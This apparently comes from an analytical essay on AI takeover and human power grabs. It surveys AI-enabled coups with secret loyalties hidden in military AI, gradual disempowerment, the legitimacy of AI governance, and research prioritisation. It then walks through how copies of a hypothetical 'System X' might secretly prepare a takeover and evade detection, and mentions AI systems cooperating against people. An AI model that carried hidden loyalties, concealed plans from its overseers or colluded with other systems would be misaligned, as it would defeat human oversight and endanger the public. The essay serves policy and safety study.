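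Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems it sells to the army, which might stay hidden until the coup. Or a few people in an AI company could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a coup. The remedies include AI systems that refuse illegal orders, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most capable models among several institutions so that each can check the others.

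Some of these remedies conflict with those for AI takeover. Keeping the most capable models in one heavily guarded project makes it harder for a model to escape or be stolen, but it also means fewer people have to agree to misuse it.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, gives a similarly broad list: sudden "wonder weapons", systemic shifts in power between countries, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as countries compete. Only the fourth involves a takeover by AI. Mitre and Predd warn that a policy that helps with one problem can make another worse. For instance, rushing to build a wonder weapon first adds to the instability.

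In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) identify general features of a world with superintelligence instead of choosing a scenario. They ask in which direction each feature should move policy, whatever a person's starting political views. For example, if AI makes the world vastly richer, giving everybody a good life becomes much cheaper, so both a libertarian and a socialist have more reason than before to support generosity. This approach gives no probabilities, but its conclusions don't depend on any particular takeover story being right.

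### Losing power gradually

People might also lose control without a coup or any single decision to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight, and companies need employees and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies lose less by ignoring people.

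States that get most of their money from oil are a partial example. They can survive without taxing their citizens, and many are less responsive to them. In rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages, provide about half of government revenue. If AI companies paid that half instead, a government would have a strong reason to listen to them before its citizens. It could then pass laws that help those companies grow, which would make it depend on them even more.

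*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups this idea with other gradual scenarios. In one of them, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects less severe harms to accumulate. Her "Perfect Storm" combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Each might be manageable alone, but a country that has lost trust in its news and institutions may not be able to respond to the next cyberattack.

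The gradual scenarios avoid several weaknesses of takeover stories, since they don't need a secret plan or an AI with hostile goals. But they need an explanation of why nobody would stop a process that takes decades and happens in public. Voters could still tax AI companies, and people could use AI to organise and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that any country that held back would lose out to its competitors, and that elections matter less when the state no longer needs voters for anything else. Norway suggests this isn't inevitable. It has large oil revenues and remains democratic, though it had strong institutions before it found oil.

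### What would make AI rule legitimate

Gradual disempowerment makes it harder to say what a takeover is. Suppose a parliament votes to let a superintelligence set the budget, and the budgets are so good that no party ever proposes ending the arrangement. After thirty years, no human understands the budget any more. People may have lost control even though nobody seized it.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether such authority could be legitimate. He starts from the idea that political theory assumes rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intelligence. Most members of a parliament couldn't run a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is rising, question the governor and change the law. They might not be able to tell whether a superintelligence was doing its job well.

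Rost proposes six tests for giving an AI a limited governing role: its authority must be legitimate and accountable, people must be able to correct it or shut it down and to contest its decisions, it must stay within its assigned role, and the arrangement must survive stress. He finds structural failures in four. With better institutions, the arrangement could probably pass two of the tests, because they could keep the AI within its role and make the system more resilient.

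The other two need new political theory. In one tradition, a government must justify its power with reasons that citizens can follow, which is impossible if nobody can understand the AI's reasoning. In another, people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with their lives. Under that standard, even a perfectly kind superintelligence dominates people if they have no effective way to resist it. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. For example, a doctor who knows what a patient should eat still has no right to force him to eat it.

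Rost also finds that normally independent checks start to fail together. If a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each missed 10% of abuses, and their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% would get past all three. But if they all relied on the same limited ability to understand what the AI is doing, they might all miss the same 10%.

These questions are worth studying before anyone builds a superintelligence, because developers who want to prevent a takeover need to know which transfers of power to prevent. A rule against AI systems using force would allow everything in the parliamentary example, while a rule against any important decision that people don't understand would forbid some uses of AI that are already common.

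### Deciding which questions to study

Researchers can't study every question, so they need a way to rank them. Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would change a plan's direction or priority, not just its details. For example, Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on AI systems with different owners cooperating against people. Having several competing AI companies would increase the danger if their systems cooperated in this way, but would offer some protection if the systems reported one another. A government that is wrong about which would happen could spend years making the problem worse.

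Calculating the value of information quantifies the same idea. Suppose a government must choose a policy before it knows where the main danger lies. The payoffs below are invented.

| | AI takeover is the main danger (chance 0.6) | Human takeover is the main danger (chance 0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: one heavily guarded AI project | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Policy B: several projects that check one another | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

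Without more information, the government should choose A, which has an expected payoff of 6. If it could find out which danger was the main one, it would choose A in the first case and B in the second, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Finding out is therefore worth 3.2, more than half of the 6 it could expect otherwise.

Research rarely gives a certain answer. If a study identifies the right danger 80% of the time, following it gives an expected payoff of 7.84, so the study is worth about 1.8. If it is right less than about 53% of the time, the government would do better to ignore it and choose A.

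Answering a question has no value for this decision if the answer can't change the choice. Suppose researchers could discover whether superintelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2032, but the date wouldn't change the payoffs. The government would choose A whatever they found. An answer that arrives after the government has committed itself has no value for the same reason.

This also helps explain why people disagree about research priorities. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that AI takeover is the main danger expects 9.5 from policy A. Perfect information would raise that only to 9.9, so research on the question looks like a waste of time to them. Someone who puts the chance at 60% would value the same research eight times as highly. Both may be reasoning correctly from different starting points, but the first person should still want to know whether the 95% is justified by more than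 a vivid takeover story.

### How the definition changes the ranking

The most useful question depends partly on what "superintelligence" means, because each definition leaves something different unsettled.

| Definition | Question that moves up the list | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Better than humans in nearly every field | Can developers control its goals? | Its abilities are already part of the definition |
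| Google DeepMind's bar for ASI | How far ahead is it of other current AI systems? | It has to beat only experts with the technology of 2010 |
| One of Bostrom's superpowers | Can it turn one kind of power into others? | It may be weak everywhere else |
| Strategically superhuman agent | Does a given system really qualify, and with what resources? | If it does, the chess argument applies |
| Transformative AI | Who would gain influence and who would lose it? | The world could change without an AI that wants power |
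| Drexler's AI services | Who controls the services? | Without an agent that has its own plans, people are the likelier threat |

Someone who uses the first definition will naturally study how to give AI systems safe goals, while someone who uses the last will study access and ownership. Each may think the other is neglecting the real problem, when they are imagining different kinds of AI.

Nobody can estimate the chance of each step in a takeover scenario without first answering some other questions. One is whether the AI would want something that people would refuse to give it, since otherwise there would be no conflict. Another is what the system has access to, because an AI that can send money starts with more options than one that can't. The writer also has to say who would be on which side, and how much the AI could achieve by thinking alone before it had to run experiments or recruit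 people. Two readers who assume different answers without stating them could assign the same scenario chances of 1% and 50%, and more detail about the final attack wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

System X would have trouble with the middle of Bostrom's scenario. Its copies could do most of the programming needed for the second phase, though they might need people to choose the experiments. Secret preparation would be harder, because it requires long-term planning, at which each copy is only average. It would also be difficult for a million copies to keep a plan secret. If each copy had only a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan in a year, and the chances were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Identical copies probably wouldn't behave independently, though, so the real figure could be much lower.

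A person who controlled System X could supply the planning it lacks. A president could use it to read his opponents' messages and to do the work of officials who might otherwise resign in protest. He would still need soldiers willing to obey him. Anyone worried about System X should find out who can give it orders, whether it would refuse an illegal order, and who else would see the order.
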